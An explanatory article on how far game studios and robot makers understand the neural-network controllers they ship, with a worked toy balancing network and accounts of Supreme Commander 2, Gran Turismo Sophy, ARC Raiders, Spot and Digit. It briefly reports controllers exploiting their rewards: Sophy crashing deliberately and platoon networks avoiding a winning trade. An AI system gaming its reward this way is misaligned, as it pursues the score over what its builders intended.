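# Neural networks that control video game characters and robots: how well their builders understand them

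## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to understand one?

A controller is the function that turns what a video game character or robot senses into its next action. For a game character, the input may be the distance to the nearest player and the positions of the walls; for a robot, it may be joint angles or camera images. The output is a button press, a steering angle or a set of motor commands. Programmers and engineers can write this function by hand, as a list of rules or a short formula, or they can train a neural network to compute it, which makes it a learned controller. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically.

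The people who build a learned controller choose the training procedure and test the result, but they usually know much less about the calculation the trained network performs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A builder who cannot explain a network's arithmetic may still know every detail of the training, and may have watched the controller run for thousands of hours. Whether builders understand a controller therefore depends on what "understand" means. The different kinds of understanding are easier to tell apart in a network small enough to work through on paper.

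### Rules written by hand and rules set by training

Control engineers call the function from sensor readings to actions a control law. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes the loop in which a machine senses, uses this function to compute an action, carries it out, and senses again. A robot repeats this loop many times a second. Each action changes the next reading, so the controller and its surroundings form a closed loop, and studying the controller alone is not enough to predict how the whole system will behave.

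A thermostat has one of the simplest control laws: it turns the heat on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. A more refined law, the PID controller, sums three terms based on the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the direction in which the error is heading. Åström and Murray estimate that engineers solve more than 95% of industrial control problems this way. An engineer can read such a law at a glance because it has three adjustable numbers, each with a known purpose.

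Machine learning researchers call the same function a policy. *ORCAID* (2026), a paper on explaining policies, writes it as π: S → A, a map from the set of possible states S to the set of possible actions A. In a learned controller, a neural network computes this map. The network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total z through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so a positive total stays the same and a negative one becomes zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, no matter how many layers it had.

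Training sets the weights, and two ways of training matter most for controllers. In reinforcement learning, the network improves by trial and error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward, without being told which actions to take. For a balancing robot, the reward might be one point for every tenth of a second spent upright, which doesn't specify how hard to correct for a given lean. The robot tries varied actions, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards the ones that led to more points. An action may affect the reward only later, so the procedure also has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it.

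In imitation learning, the builder records demonstrations by an expert and adjusts the weights until the network reproduces them. The expert can be a person or another controller. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) used a standard linear control law as the expert, and one of the two policies it trained performed as well as that law. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network for robot manipulation that learned from only 20 demonstrations.

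### A network small enough to read

Consider a robot that balances on two wheels. It works like the Segway, which, as FBSwiki's *Balance systems* explains, drives forward when its rider leans forward and so stays upright. The robot senses its lean angle x1 (positive when it leans forward) and its lean rate x2 (positive when it is tipping forward). Its controller has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, 2x1 + x2)

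h2 = max(0, −2x1 − x2)

and two outputs, a motor command u and an estimate p of the power the motor will draw:

u = h1 − h2

p = h1 + h2

The network has eight weights, four into the hidden units and four out of them, and every bias is zero. Here is what it computes for three readings, in arbitrary units.

| Lean angle x1 | Lean rate x2 | h1 | h2 | Motor command u | Power draw p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
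| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

In the top row the robot leans forward and the wheels drive forward to catch it. In the middle row it leans forward by the same amount but is already swinging back fast, so the motor pushes the other way to keep it from overshooting.

The formula u = 2x1 + x2 holds for every other reading too. Let z = 2x1 + x2. When z is positive, h1 equals z and h2 is zero, so u = z. When z is negative, h1 is zero and h2 equals −z, so u = 0 − (−z) = z. When z is zero, h1, h2 and u are all zero. The bends in h1 and h2 cancel in u, but not in the power estimate p, which is the absolute value of z.

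The formula for u has a familiar form. Åström and Murray write the feedback law for a system with two measured quantities as u = −k1x1 − k2x2, plus a term for any target the operator sets. The minus signs are a convention, and here k1 = −2 and k2 = −1, because a positive command drives the wheels towards the lean. *Learning Ball-balancing Robot Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a law of this form for a robot that balances on a ball, with lean angles and lean rates as its inputs. Two numbers, both with meanings an engineer would recognise, fully explain the network. The 2 sets how strongly the wheels respond to the lean, and the 1 damps the swing.

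### Why the same reading fails in a large network

This success depended largely on lucky weights. If a single weight changes, so that h2 = max(0, −x1 − x2), the bends no longer cancel, and the motor command follows four different formulas, depending on which hidden units are on. The command u is still 2x1 + x2 with only h1 on, but it is x1 + x2 with only h2 on and 3x1 + 2x2 with both on. With both off, u is zero, which happens when the robot leans backward and swings forward at a rate between one and two times the lean. A patient reader can still work out all four cases on a sheet of paper, but the controller is no longer a textbook feedback law.

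Every network of ReLU units divides its input space into regions. Inside each region, the output is a linear formula fixed by which units are on. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the regions that learned controllers passed through while moving four simulated bodies: a walker, an ant, a swimmer and a "half cheetah". The theoretical maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the density of regions along a movement grew far more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of units, with a small extra increase for deeper networks. For the half cheetah, training increased the number of region crossings along a fixed path by only about 50%.

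So the patchwork is less complicated than it could be, but every region still has its own formula, with a coefficient for every pairing of an input with an output. The largest of these controllers, which is very small by current standards, had three layers of 64 units and therefore 8,192 weights between the hidden layers alone.

One can always describe a controller's behavior near a single input. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, does roughly this with the tools of control engineering. He approximates the network by a linear system around one input, then ranks the hidden units by how strongly the input affects them and how strongly they affect the output. The method gives clear answers on toy networks with four and six hidden units, but the answers hold only near the chosen input, and Moon found that moving to a different input could change which units mattered most. Even a thousand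 of these local descriptions would not explain how the controller works unless someone found what they have in common.

The units in a deep network are also hard to interpret. In the tiny network, h1 is easy to interpret because it is computed from a lean angle and a lean rate. But most units in a deep network take their inputs from other units, and those inputs have no labels. Early research often studied units one at a time, hoping that each represented one thing, but single units turned out to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, as Sharkey and colleagues recount.

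Complete access to a system's parts is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to the chip from an early Atari games console while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Enthusiasts had already mapped all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and every wire. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Some transistors stopped only one game. A researcher could wrongly conclude that such a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, when it does a simple job, such as addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need in a way the other games did not. Engineers understand this chip in terms of registers, adders and instructions because people designed it in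 those terms. Nobody designed the computations in a trained network, so researchers have to discover the equivalent vocabulary, if one exists.

Researchers disagree about whether a learned controller has a description compact enough to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt it in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. One can inspect every weight and activation of a network that plays Go and still be unable to say why it plays one move rather than another. They argue that this is because understanding requires a compact description. A tic-tac-toe player who follows three rules will never lose, although 255,168 different games are possible. No one knows of a similarly compact description for Go, and any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that matters. In their view, the complexity comes from the task, so any network that does the task well must contain it.

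That argument is weaker for some controllers than for others. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simple domains permit good compact models, and their example is the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. Balancing on two wheels looks much more like that reflex than like playing Go, and a network with thousands of weights could be doing something simple in a roundabout way. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) argues more generally that shorter descriptions of trained networks probably exist, citing work in which researchers could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. Predicting the weights doesn't yet explain what the network does, though. Sharkey and colleagues mention a better precedent, a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Researchers later worked out that it used a method people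 could understand but would not have thought to look for, a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves.

### Five things a builder may know

People may say a builder "understands" a learned controller if the builder knows how training produced the network, how the controller behaves, what its activations represent, how it computes its output step by step, or what it can never do. Even with a network of eight weights, a builder can know some of these things without knowing the others.

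Suppose a builder trained the balancing network by reinforcement learning. She knows the reward, the training program and the number of trials, but she cannot deduce from these that the weights came out as 2 and 1, since other pairs of numbers might keep the robot up just as well. Someone who sees only the weights can derive the feedback law, but cannot tell whether the network came from trial and error, from imitating a textbook controller, or from somebody typing in eight numbers. Lillicrap and Kording regard knowledge of training as more useful than knowledge of the weights for anyone who wants to change a system or build another. For large networks it is also easier to get, because a training program of less than 100 lines can produce millions of weights.

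Behavioural understanding means being able to use tests and experience to predict what a controller will do. A tester who never opens the robot could push it, record the readings and commands, and arrive at u = 2x1 + x2. This formula would predict the original network's commands perfectly. It would also work for the altered network in every test where the robot leaned forward and tipped forward, but it would fail when the robot leaned backward and swung forward, where the motor may do nothing. Tests support predictions about situations like the ones tested, but it is not always obvious which situations are alike.

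Another kind of understanding is knowing what the activations represent. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fits a probe, a linear formula that reads a chosen quantity out of the activations, to a large robot model. In the balancing network, h1 − h2 gives 2x1 + x2 exactly, but the lean angle can't be recovered from the hidden units, because a lean of 0.1 with no movement and a lean of zero with a rate of 0.2 both give h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0. A quantity that can be read out may also have no effect on what the network does. If both weights leading out of h1 were zero, h1 would still track how urgently the robot needed to drive forward, but the motor would not respond to it.

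Mechanistic understanding means being able to describe the internal steps by which the network computes its action. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires both an algorithm that matches the behaviour and tracks the internal computation, and an account of where in the network that algorithm is implemented. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the activations, layer by layer. The tester's formula does not meet this standard, even where it predicts u perfectly, because it has no intermediate values. The full explanation is that the network computes 2x1 + x2, puts the positive part in h1 and the negative part in h2, and then subtracts one from the other. A single unit without a ReLU would produce the same motor command through different steps, and no test of the motor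 command could distinguish the two.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. That seems the right standard, since an account of the internal steps that predicted nothing would be hard to distinguish from an invented one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that researchers also need behavioural evidence to form a plausible idea of the mechanism.

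The last kind of knowledge concerns what a controller can never do. The power estimate p can never fall below zero, because it is the sum of two activations that a ReLU keeps at zero or above. Proving this requires no tests and no knowledge of the training or of the four weights that lead into the hidden units. But someone who knows all eight weights and every step of the computation still cannot promise that the robot will stay upright. In Åström and Murray's analysis, the stability of a closed loop depends on both the feedback law and the physics of the machine. With the same network, a light robot may recover from a push that knocks over a top-heavy one.

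## What do game studios know about the networks they ship?

The makers of a commercial game know what goes into a network, what comes out and how they trained it. They also decide how much of the game the network controls. In Supreme Commander 2 (2010), small networks choose targets for groups of tanks and aircraft. In the racing game Gran Turismo, a network does all the driving for a car. In ARC Raiders (2025), a network moves the legs of large machines while ordinary code decides where they should go. The makers of all three have talked publicly about how they built and corrected these networks, but much less about what the hidden units compute.

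### Supreme Commander 2: choosing a target

Supreme Commander 2 is a strategy game in which players build bases and send out armies. The computer opponent sorts its units into groups called platoons. When a platoon meets the enemy, a neural network helps it decide what to attack and whether to stay. *Neural Networks in Supreme Commander 2*, a set of slides by Robbins, the engineer who built this part of the game, describes four networks and gives a layout of 34 inputs, 98 hidden units and 15 outputs. With one weight per connection, this layout has 34 × 98 = 3,332 weights into the hidden units and 98 × 15 = 1,470 out of them, or 4,802 in total. If all four networks share the layout, the game contains 19,208 weights, not counting any biases.

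The inputs all have plain meanings. The game measures 17 things about the platoon and the same 17 about the enemies it has met, including the number of units, their health, shields and speed, and the damage they can do at short, medium and long range. It compares the platoon with the enemies and the enemies with the platoon, which gives 34 numbers. Each output stands for an action, such as attacking the closest, weakest or most valuable enemy. If no attack looks good enough, the platoon runs away.

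Robbins later explained what "good enough" meant in Planetary Annihilation, another strategy game, where he used many of the same techniques. Posting on the game's forum as Sorian (2014), he wrote in *Upcoming AI Neural Net Change* that every output lies between 0 and 1, and that a value below 0.5 means the action will turn out badly. If every action scored below 0.5, the platoon retreated.

Robbins trained the Supreme Commander 2 networks by having platoons choose actions at random, ignoring the network's recommendations. After each fight, the game measured the 17 quantities again and compared each side's losses to produce a score, which he calls fitness, for whether the platoon hurt the enemy more than the enemy hurt it. Health alone is not enough to judge a decision, since a platoon can win a battle and still have chosen poorly. The training program then adjusted the network's weights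 to move the output for the chosen action closer to the score. After enough fights, each output estimates how well a fight will go if the platoon takes that action. Training took an hour per network, plus time for testing, and ran without supervision.

Robbins therefore knew exactly what the network's inputs and outputs meant. He did not know how the network turned one into the other, and did not need to. His slides present this as an advantage. A programmer writing the rules by hand would have to decide whether speed mattered and how to weigh it against health, whereas training took care of both. Robbins also admits that he had no idea what the best action was. He could have learned more about the network without examining its internals, for instance by changing the speed input and checking whether the outputs changed, but he could ship the game without doing so.

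He relied on visual debugging, which he calls crucial, to find out whether the networks worked. It showed him whether a platoon behaved oddly because of the network's output or because of the ordinary code that moved the platoon and its units. If the network was at fault, finding which of its 4,802 weights were responsible would have required a different kind of investigation.

One such fault concerned the ACU, the armoured unit that represents a player's commander. In the game's Assassination mode, destroying the enemy's ACU wins the match, so it is well worth losing a whole platoon to kill one. The networks avoided this trade because the fitness score Robbins gave them left out the rule for winning and treated losing a platoon to destroy a single unit as a bad result. Robbins lists the problem under the heading that networks are sometimes too smart. The number of ACUs was among the 17 measurements,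 so killing one did count for something, but evidently not enough to outweigh the loss of a platoon.

Robbins fixed this by adding three checks to the training, which were whether there was an ACU, whether it blew up, and whether the platoon was attacking it. If all three were true, the training program counted the decision as a good one. The patch notes in Shacknews' *Supreme Commander 2 PC Patch Improves AI*, from April 2010, describe this fix or a similar one. They say that in Assassination matches the studio was "artificially inflating the Neural Net data" to make attacks on the ACU more desirable. Robbins could tell from the score why the networks avoided the trade, and that was enough to fix the problem. Neither account mentions anyone tracing it to particular hidden units.

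The same patch notes show that little of the computer opponent was a neural network. They list about 45 changes to the AI, and only one mentions neural networks. Others stop the opponent from building more than three transports when it has no use for them, or make it place its shields closer together when the enemy has artillery. In Eurogamer's interview *Supreme Commander 2*, studio head Chris Taylor spoke of "a little bit of neural net AI" added to the handcrafted AI.

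### What Robbins learned from the next game

Robbins kept the division of labour in Planetary Annihilation. He told players on the forum that networks replace "just small parts" of the AI (Sorian, 2013, *For Backers Only*). A player had just complained that many people use neural networks as if they know the networks work but can't explain why. Robbins replied by describing which decisions the networks would take over, such as when a platoon should run away because it is outmatched, but he did not address why they work. In the same discussion, a player recalled Robbins saying in a talk on Supreme Commander 2 that its networks stayed fixed after training because changing them during play would have put the game out of sync.

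Sorian's work on retreating shows how much a builder can do by reasoning about a network's outputs alone. With the 0.5 threshold, platoons sometimes ran from fights when they were too deep in enemy territory to escape and would have done better to stay and cause some damage. Sorian therefore trained the network to estimate the result of running away, just as it did for every attack. He did not let it choose that action directly, because he foresaw that fleeing would look like the best choice far too often, since often neither side takes any damage when a platoon flees. Instead, the game set the threshold to 0.5 or the score for running away, whichever was lower.

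Suppose a platoon's best attack scores 0.35. Under the old rule, it retreats. Under the new rule, if running away scores only 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the platoon fights on. If running away scores 0.7, the threshold stays at 0.5 and the platoon still retreats. Robbins wrote this part of the decision, so anyone can follow it on paper. But the scores come from the network, and there is no similar explanation of how it produces them.

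By 2015 Sorian had moved to a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units. In *New neural networks coming to PA*, Sorian (2015) reported that at least three rounds of training failed just because of the random weights they started from. When a player asked what difference the new networks would make, he answered that the AI "should use its units differently and possibly better", and that he was finally seeing it wiggle its Dox, a type of unit in the game. His understanding of the network's behaviour was still at an early stage. He had seen the new behaviour and liked it, but "possibly" suggests he did not yet know whether it won more battles.

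### Gran Turismo Sophy: driving the whole car

The network in Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy has a far larger role. It races cars in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation series known for simulating driving in detail. Sony's researchers described the original version in the journal *Nature* in 2022. The network receives numbers rather than pictures: the car's speed and acceleration, the load on its tyres, the shape of the road ahead, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. It had to find a racing line by reinforcement learning because no programmer gave it one to follow.

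Sophy gained points for progress around the course and for overtaking, and lost points for leaving the track, hitting walls, sliding its tyres and colliding with other cars. There were separate penalties for running into the back of another car and for other unsporting contact. Each component of this reward is a short formula that a builder can read, and each reflects something Sony wanted, but combining them is difficult. A driver can gain by pushing its way past if the penalty for contact is too small, and may give way to anyone who comes near if it is too large. Human race stewards argue over who caused a collision, so any formula for blame will be wrong in some cases.

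Sony had more than 1,000 consoles for training and testing its drivers. But about a week before Sophy's first match against professional drivers in July 2021, the team found that it was crashing deliberately, and changed the rewards to stop it. Either the earlier tests had missed the behaviour or a recent round of training had introduced it, since each round produces a new network that behaves differently. Both possibilities are a problem for a builder who relies on testing. In July, Sophy was faster than the professionals in time trials, but its team lost the team race. Its team won the rematch that October.

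The repair resembles the one Robbins made for the ACU. Sony's team saw an unwanted behaviour, worked out what in the reward might encourage it, changed the reward and tested again. This requires a good understanding of training and of racing, but a team can do it without knowing, or finding out, where in the network the decision to crash takes place. A builder who fixes a fault this way also has to rely on tests to show that it is gone.

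Sony's researchers have also used a method called SHAP to study which properties of a car affect the network's output. A controller that drives many different cars needs a description of each, and SHAP can rank the items in that description by their influence. It starts from a baseline, such as the network's average output, then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Each input's score is its average change over every possible order of the inputs. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline.

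The two-wheeled balancing robot shows what a builder can and can't learn from such scores. Its motor command is u = 2x1 + x2, where x1 is the lean angle and x2 is the lean rate. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, SHAP gives a lean of 0.10 a score of 0.20 and a rate of −0.30 a score of −0.30. These scores exactly match the two terms of the formula and add up to the command of −0.10.

SHAP scores are less helpful for the robot's power estimate, p = |2x1 + x2|, which is 0.10 at the same reading. Revealing the lean first raises p from 0 to 0.20. Revealing it second, after the rate has raised p to 0.30, lowers p by 0.20. The two changes average to zero, so the lean's score is zero. That score is calculated correctly, but a builder who took it to mean that the lean doesn't matter would be wrong, because without the lean the estimate would be three times as large.

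SHAP also uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so its scores don't show the steps in between. Sony can use a ranking of car features to see which facts about a car most influence the network's output, which is useful when something goes wrong with one type of car. Sony can't use it to learn how the network combines those facts with the road ahead to take a corner, or why it overtakes.

Sophy has since moved from exhibition matches into Gran Turismo 7, where players first raced against it in 2023. Sony released Sophy 3.0 in December 2025. The old team-race results matter less to players than whether Sophy races hard without spoiling their fun, which Sony also has to judge by watching races.

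### ARC Raiders: moving the legs

In ARC Raiders, a shooter by Embark Studios, players fight one another and hostile machines. Singh-Blom (2026), who leads machine learning research at Embark, promised in *Learning to Move*, a conference talk announcement, to show how the studio taught its AI to "walk, run, stumble, and fight with intent". He described a smaller role for the network in an interview for 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, where he said learning is "strictly for locomotion". The network determines how a legged machine places its feet and moves its body. Flying drones don't need it, because the standard control methods for real drones work well enough.

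Embark needed a learned controller because it wanted its machines to be physical objects. In most games an enemy plays an animation, and the game always tracks its position. In ARC Raiders, a player can knock a machine off its path, and it has to recover its balance like a real robot. The studio borrowed reinforcement learning from robotics and added help that no robot has, an invisible force that the game can apply to lift a machine when it starts to fall. So when a machine recovers, its builders cannot assume the network did it alone.

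The machines have no cameras, because rendering the images on the game's servers would take too much computing power. An early version measured the height of the ground with a grid above the robot. This worked outdoors but failed inside buildings, presumably because measuring from above can't distinguish a roof from a floor. When Embark improved the sensing, the machines could move through interiors. A builder can understand this failure without knowing the network's weights, because no training will make a network distinguish two situations that produce the same input.

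Ordinary code controls the machines' behaviour above the level of leg movement. Much of it consists of behaviour trees, branching lists of conditions and actions that a programmer writes and can read. In 80 Level's example of a machine with a box in front of it, the behaviour tree sets the machine to go forward, and the locomotion network determines whether it goes over the box or around it. Embark's AI team also uses utility AI, in which hand-written formulas score the available actions. Singh-Blom credits this team for much of what players take for intelligence, and calls the result "less magical than it seems".

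Some players of Arc Raiders became convinced that its machines were studying them and learning new tactics. PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* quotes the game's design director, Virgil Watkins, who credits the smart behaviour to Embark's own developers. Before the game came out, he had told PCGamesN that reinforcement learning was for the movement of the larger drones with several legs. The players had watched the machines for many hours and still credited the wrong part of the program. Embark could correct them without looking inside the network because it had chosen what the network would control.

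The machines change over time because Embark's developers retrain them. When the developers see something interesting, perhaps in a player's video, they build training scenarios that encourage more of it. They vary the position of objects between attempts so that the network doesn't come to depend on one particular room. ConsolePCGaming reports that after a streamer escaped from a Leaper, a jumping machine, by ducking into a tunnel, the studio improved the Leaper's ability to get around enclosed spaces. The report is second-hand, but it fits Singh-Blom's account of how the team works.

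He also described a video, shared inside the company, of a Leaper in a dome that the team hadn't known it could enter. They had no idea how it got there. An explosion might have pushed it in, or it might have squeezed through a gap. A recording of the Leaper's positions would probably show what happened, but a perfect explanation of the network's weights would not, because the weights contain no record of an explosion. The story is therefore better evidence that a closed loop is hard to predict than that the team didn't understand the network. Singh-Blom points out that with millions of players, one-in-a-million events happen all the time.

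The developers didn't treat it as a fault either. They enjoy such moments and built the game around physics to get them. Embark can accept surprises because a Leaper in the wrong place will, at worst, make a player lose a match.

### Why more studios don't do this

In 2020, Microsoft researchers Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann published interviews with 17 people who created computer-controlled characters at large studios, small studios and industrial research labs. The interviewees reported difficulties at every stage, from designing a character to building it and judging the result. The study is useful as history but provides little evidence about shipped networks, because the interviewees who used reinforcement learning had built only demonstrations, which don't have to keep working through a year of design changes or with a million players.

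Robbins and Singh-Blom shipped products, and the obstacles they describe are mostly practical. For example, Robbins explained in Engadget's *Meet the computer that's learning to kill* (2014) that designers usually want more say over how an opponent plays, whereas his networks acted on what they had learned and not on "specifically what a designer wants". He saw this as a strength because it made the opponent more flexible, but it would be a problem for a designer who needs a boss to jump on the third beat of the music.

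Changing the design after training can also be difficult. In Supreme Commander 2, the networks still worked well when designers adjusted the strength of the units, but Robbins warned that any change to the behaviours or to the networks themselves meant starting the training again. Each network took an hour to train, which he found acceptable. Embark needed a team of five to ten people working for years, and nearly cut its system more than once. According to 80 Level, this was because the system did not meet the studio's standard of quality, and at some points the movement didn't look good enough.

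A method called adversarial motion priors made it workable. During training, a second network tries to tell the controller's movements from a set of example animations, and the controller earns reward when the second network mistakes its movements for the examples. Animators therefore have some influence over the controller, because they can supply examples of the style they want. The method also makes the reward harder to interpret. Sony could write down a penalty for hitting a wall, but here part of the score comes from another trained network, and nobody has written down that network's criteria.

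Singh-Blom does not mention the lack of an internal explanation among the reasons other studios have stayed away. The arrangement he describes makes that lack easier to tolerate, because a designer who wants a machine to guard a door can still edit a behaviour tree. But he expects Embark to let the network make more of the decisions as the models improve, such as whether to squeeze through a gap or jump over an obstacle. A designer who dislikes one of those decisions will have to change the training.

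## What do robot makers know about the networks in their machines?

Robot makers can't treat surprises as lightly as Embark does, because a walking robot that falls can break or land on someone. A game network runs in the same simulated world it trained in, but a robot's network usually trains in simulation and then has to work with real floors, worn motors and noisy sensors. Robot makers therefore test their controllers at length. Several have described their training and testing publicly, but they have published far less about how a trained network produces a command.

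### Spot: a network working with hand-written control

Spot is a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for jobs such as inspecting factories. It walked for years without a learned controller. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both the old system and its replacement.

The old system used model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC controller contains equations for how the robot moves. It uses them to predict the results of different actions over the next few moments, picks the best action, starts to carry it out, and then predicts again. Spot ran dozens of these predictions at once, each with a different plan for where to put its feet, in less than a millisecond. Other software scored the results and chose the best. Robots with this system averaged hundreds of hours of walking between falls.

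Boston Dynamics describes MPC as "intuitive" and "debuggable", and its engineers could adjust it to change how the robot moved. But they had trouble improving the scoring. For example, one customer needed Spot to climb over the edge of a container on a floor that might be wet or greasy. Engineers could change the scoring to handle a case like this, but they risked making Spot worse in other situations. Running dozens of predictions in parallel also took a lot of computing power.

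The company kept the model-based controller and added a network for the part of the walking strategy that was hardest to program. Spot no longer needs to run many MPC controllers in parallel, which suggests that the network has replaced the old scoring software and that a single MPC controller now carries out the plan. The post does not give the network's size.

This arrangement keeps much of the system readable, but the equations still limit the system. In an experiment, Boston Dynamics combined a learned controller with a model-based one that did not assume a regular stepping rhythm, and the robot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high.

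### How to make a walking controller

An engineer first needs a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body moves under gravity, motor forces and contact with the ground. A robot learning by trial and error falls often, and simulated falls do no damage. Simulation also saves time. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports fitting decades of simulated practice into three or four days.

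Next, the engineer decides what the network will sense and what its outputs will mean. Typical inputs are the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the previous command. For the output, Humanoid's *Deployment-Ready RL*, an engineer's talk about putting learned controllers on real robots, describes a common choice. The network does not set the motor forces itself. It adjusts a target angle for each joint, and a short hand-written formula moves the joint towards that target:

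target angle = reference angle + scale × network output

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The reference angle might be the joint's position when the robot is standing. The torque formula is the PID law without the term for accumulated error. Suppose a knee has a reference angle of 0.60 radians, the scale is 0.25, and the network outputs 0.5. The target angle is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725 radians. If Kp = 80, Kd = 2, and the knee is at 0.70 radians and moving at 0.5 radians per second, the torque is 80 × 0.025 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 newton-metre.

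The engineer chose the reference angle, the scale, Kp and Kd, so she knows that an output of zero would pull the knee towards its standing position. If she limits the output to between −1 and 1, she knows that the target will stay within 0.25 radians of that position. But training alone set the weights that made the network produce 0.5 at that moment.

The engineer also writes the reward. Spot's reward had terms for following navigation commands, not falling and not bumping its body into things. As with Sophy, the balance between the terms matters. For example, a reward might give one point for each second at the commanded speed and subtract 50 points for each fall. A fast gait that falls once every 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) averages 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95 points per second. A cautious gait that never falls, but is often a little slow, might average 0.90. Training would favour the fast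 gait unless the engineer raised the penalty above 100 points.

No simulator matches the real world exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics. Boston Dynamics ran over a million simulations of Spot with random stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction. A network trained on only one kind of floor can come to depend on its exact friction, so training on many kinds gives it a better chance on a real floor that nobody has measured. The engineer chooses the range of floors, and the network learns how to walk on them during training.

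Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) compared sensor data from a real Spot robot with data from a simulated one. One of its measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one set of data must move to match the other. If a simulated joint gives readings of 1, 2 and 3 and the real one gives 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. An automatic search then adjusted physical quantities that are hard to measure on Spot to bring the two sets of data closer together. With controllers trained in the improved simulator, the real robot ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller.

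A simulator also contains information that a real robot can't sense, such as the exact friction under each foot. In teacher-student training, a "teacher" network learns to walk with this information, and a "student" network learns to copy it using only realistic sensors. The student can have trouble copying the teacher if the teacher's decisions depend on information the student doesn't have. Georgia Tech (2026) describes a method by Feiyang Wu, a doctoral student there, that trains both networks together and lets the teacher also learn from the student's experience, so the teacher can learn what a robot with limited sensors is able to do.

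After training, engineers copy the network onto the robot. NVIDIA, which makes the simulator that many of these projects use, explains in a technical post how to do this with Spot. The software on the robot has to compute the same inputs the network received in simulation. If it supplied the joint angles in a different order, for example, the network would still produce commands, but they would make no sense.

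Boston Dynamics then tested the new controller, first in simulations of increasing difficulty. For instance, it lowered the friction to find the slipperiest floor Spot could reliably cross. It also checked that the new controller still did well in hundreds of situations that the old one had handled. Next, it installed the controller on its internal fleet of robots, which run day and night for a total of over 2,000 hours a week. The robots walked indoors and outdoors, on different stairs and floors and in simulated weather, and engineers reviewed their logs. After thousands of hours of testing, Boston Dynamics released the controller to customers in a software update.

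Boston Dynamics says in a post that Spot now falls less often, even on very slick or irregular surfaces, both in the company's own fleet and with customers. Its engineers are in a good position to know this, but the post gives no new figure for the time between falls, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

ANYbotics gives even less detail about ANYmal, another four-legged robot for industrial sites. Its learned walking software, Trekker, trains in simulation on challenges covering terrain, efficiency, posture and the limits of the hardware. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* states that the best version then goes through "rigorous testing" on the physical robot before the rest of the fleet receives it, but doesn't describe the tests. The company reports that Trekker is much more robust than controllers that use a model to compute the robot's movements as it walks, and ANYbotics'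 *Behind Trekker Data* adds that it needs only a fraction of their computing power. Both claims are plausible given what Boston Dynamics found, but neither page gives numbers to support them.

### Digit and Helix 02: networks that move the whole body

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that lifts and carries things. A robot arm bolted to the floor is fairly easy to control with equations, but a legged robot's physics changes each time a foot touches or leaves the ground. Engineers often simplify the problem by assuming the feet stay planted while the hands work. This makes the equations manageable but limits how far the robot can reach and prevents it from taking a step when something pushes it.

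Agility replaced this assumption with a network of fewer than one million weights. The network, an LSTM, keeps some memory of earlier inputs. Other software gives it target positions and orientations for the hands and torso, and it moves the whole body to reach them, taking steps when needed. In a demonstration where Digit shopped for groceries, an object detector located the items and a state machine, which is a list of stages with rules for moving between them, chose what to do next. An engineer could still read that part of the robot's behaviour.

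Agility picked hand targets at random from the robot's whole reach and rewarded the network for getting close to them. Many similar controllers learn from recordings of human movement, which leave gaps because people rarely stretch their arms to the limit. Agility also trained the network to go to a position rather than match a speed. Matching a speed is easier to learn, but a robot trained that way needs a person or another program to steer it back when it drifts off course. An engineer who knows that the network was trained to reach positions can predict that Digit will return to its spot after a shove, even without knowing how the network does it.

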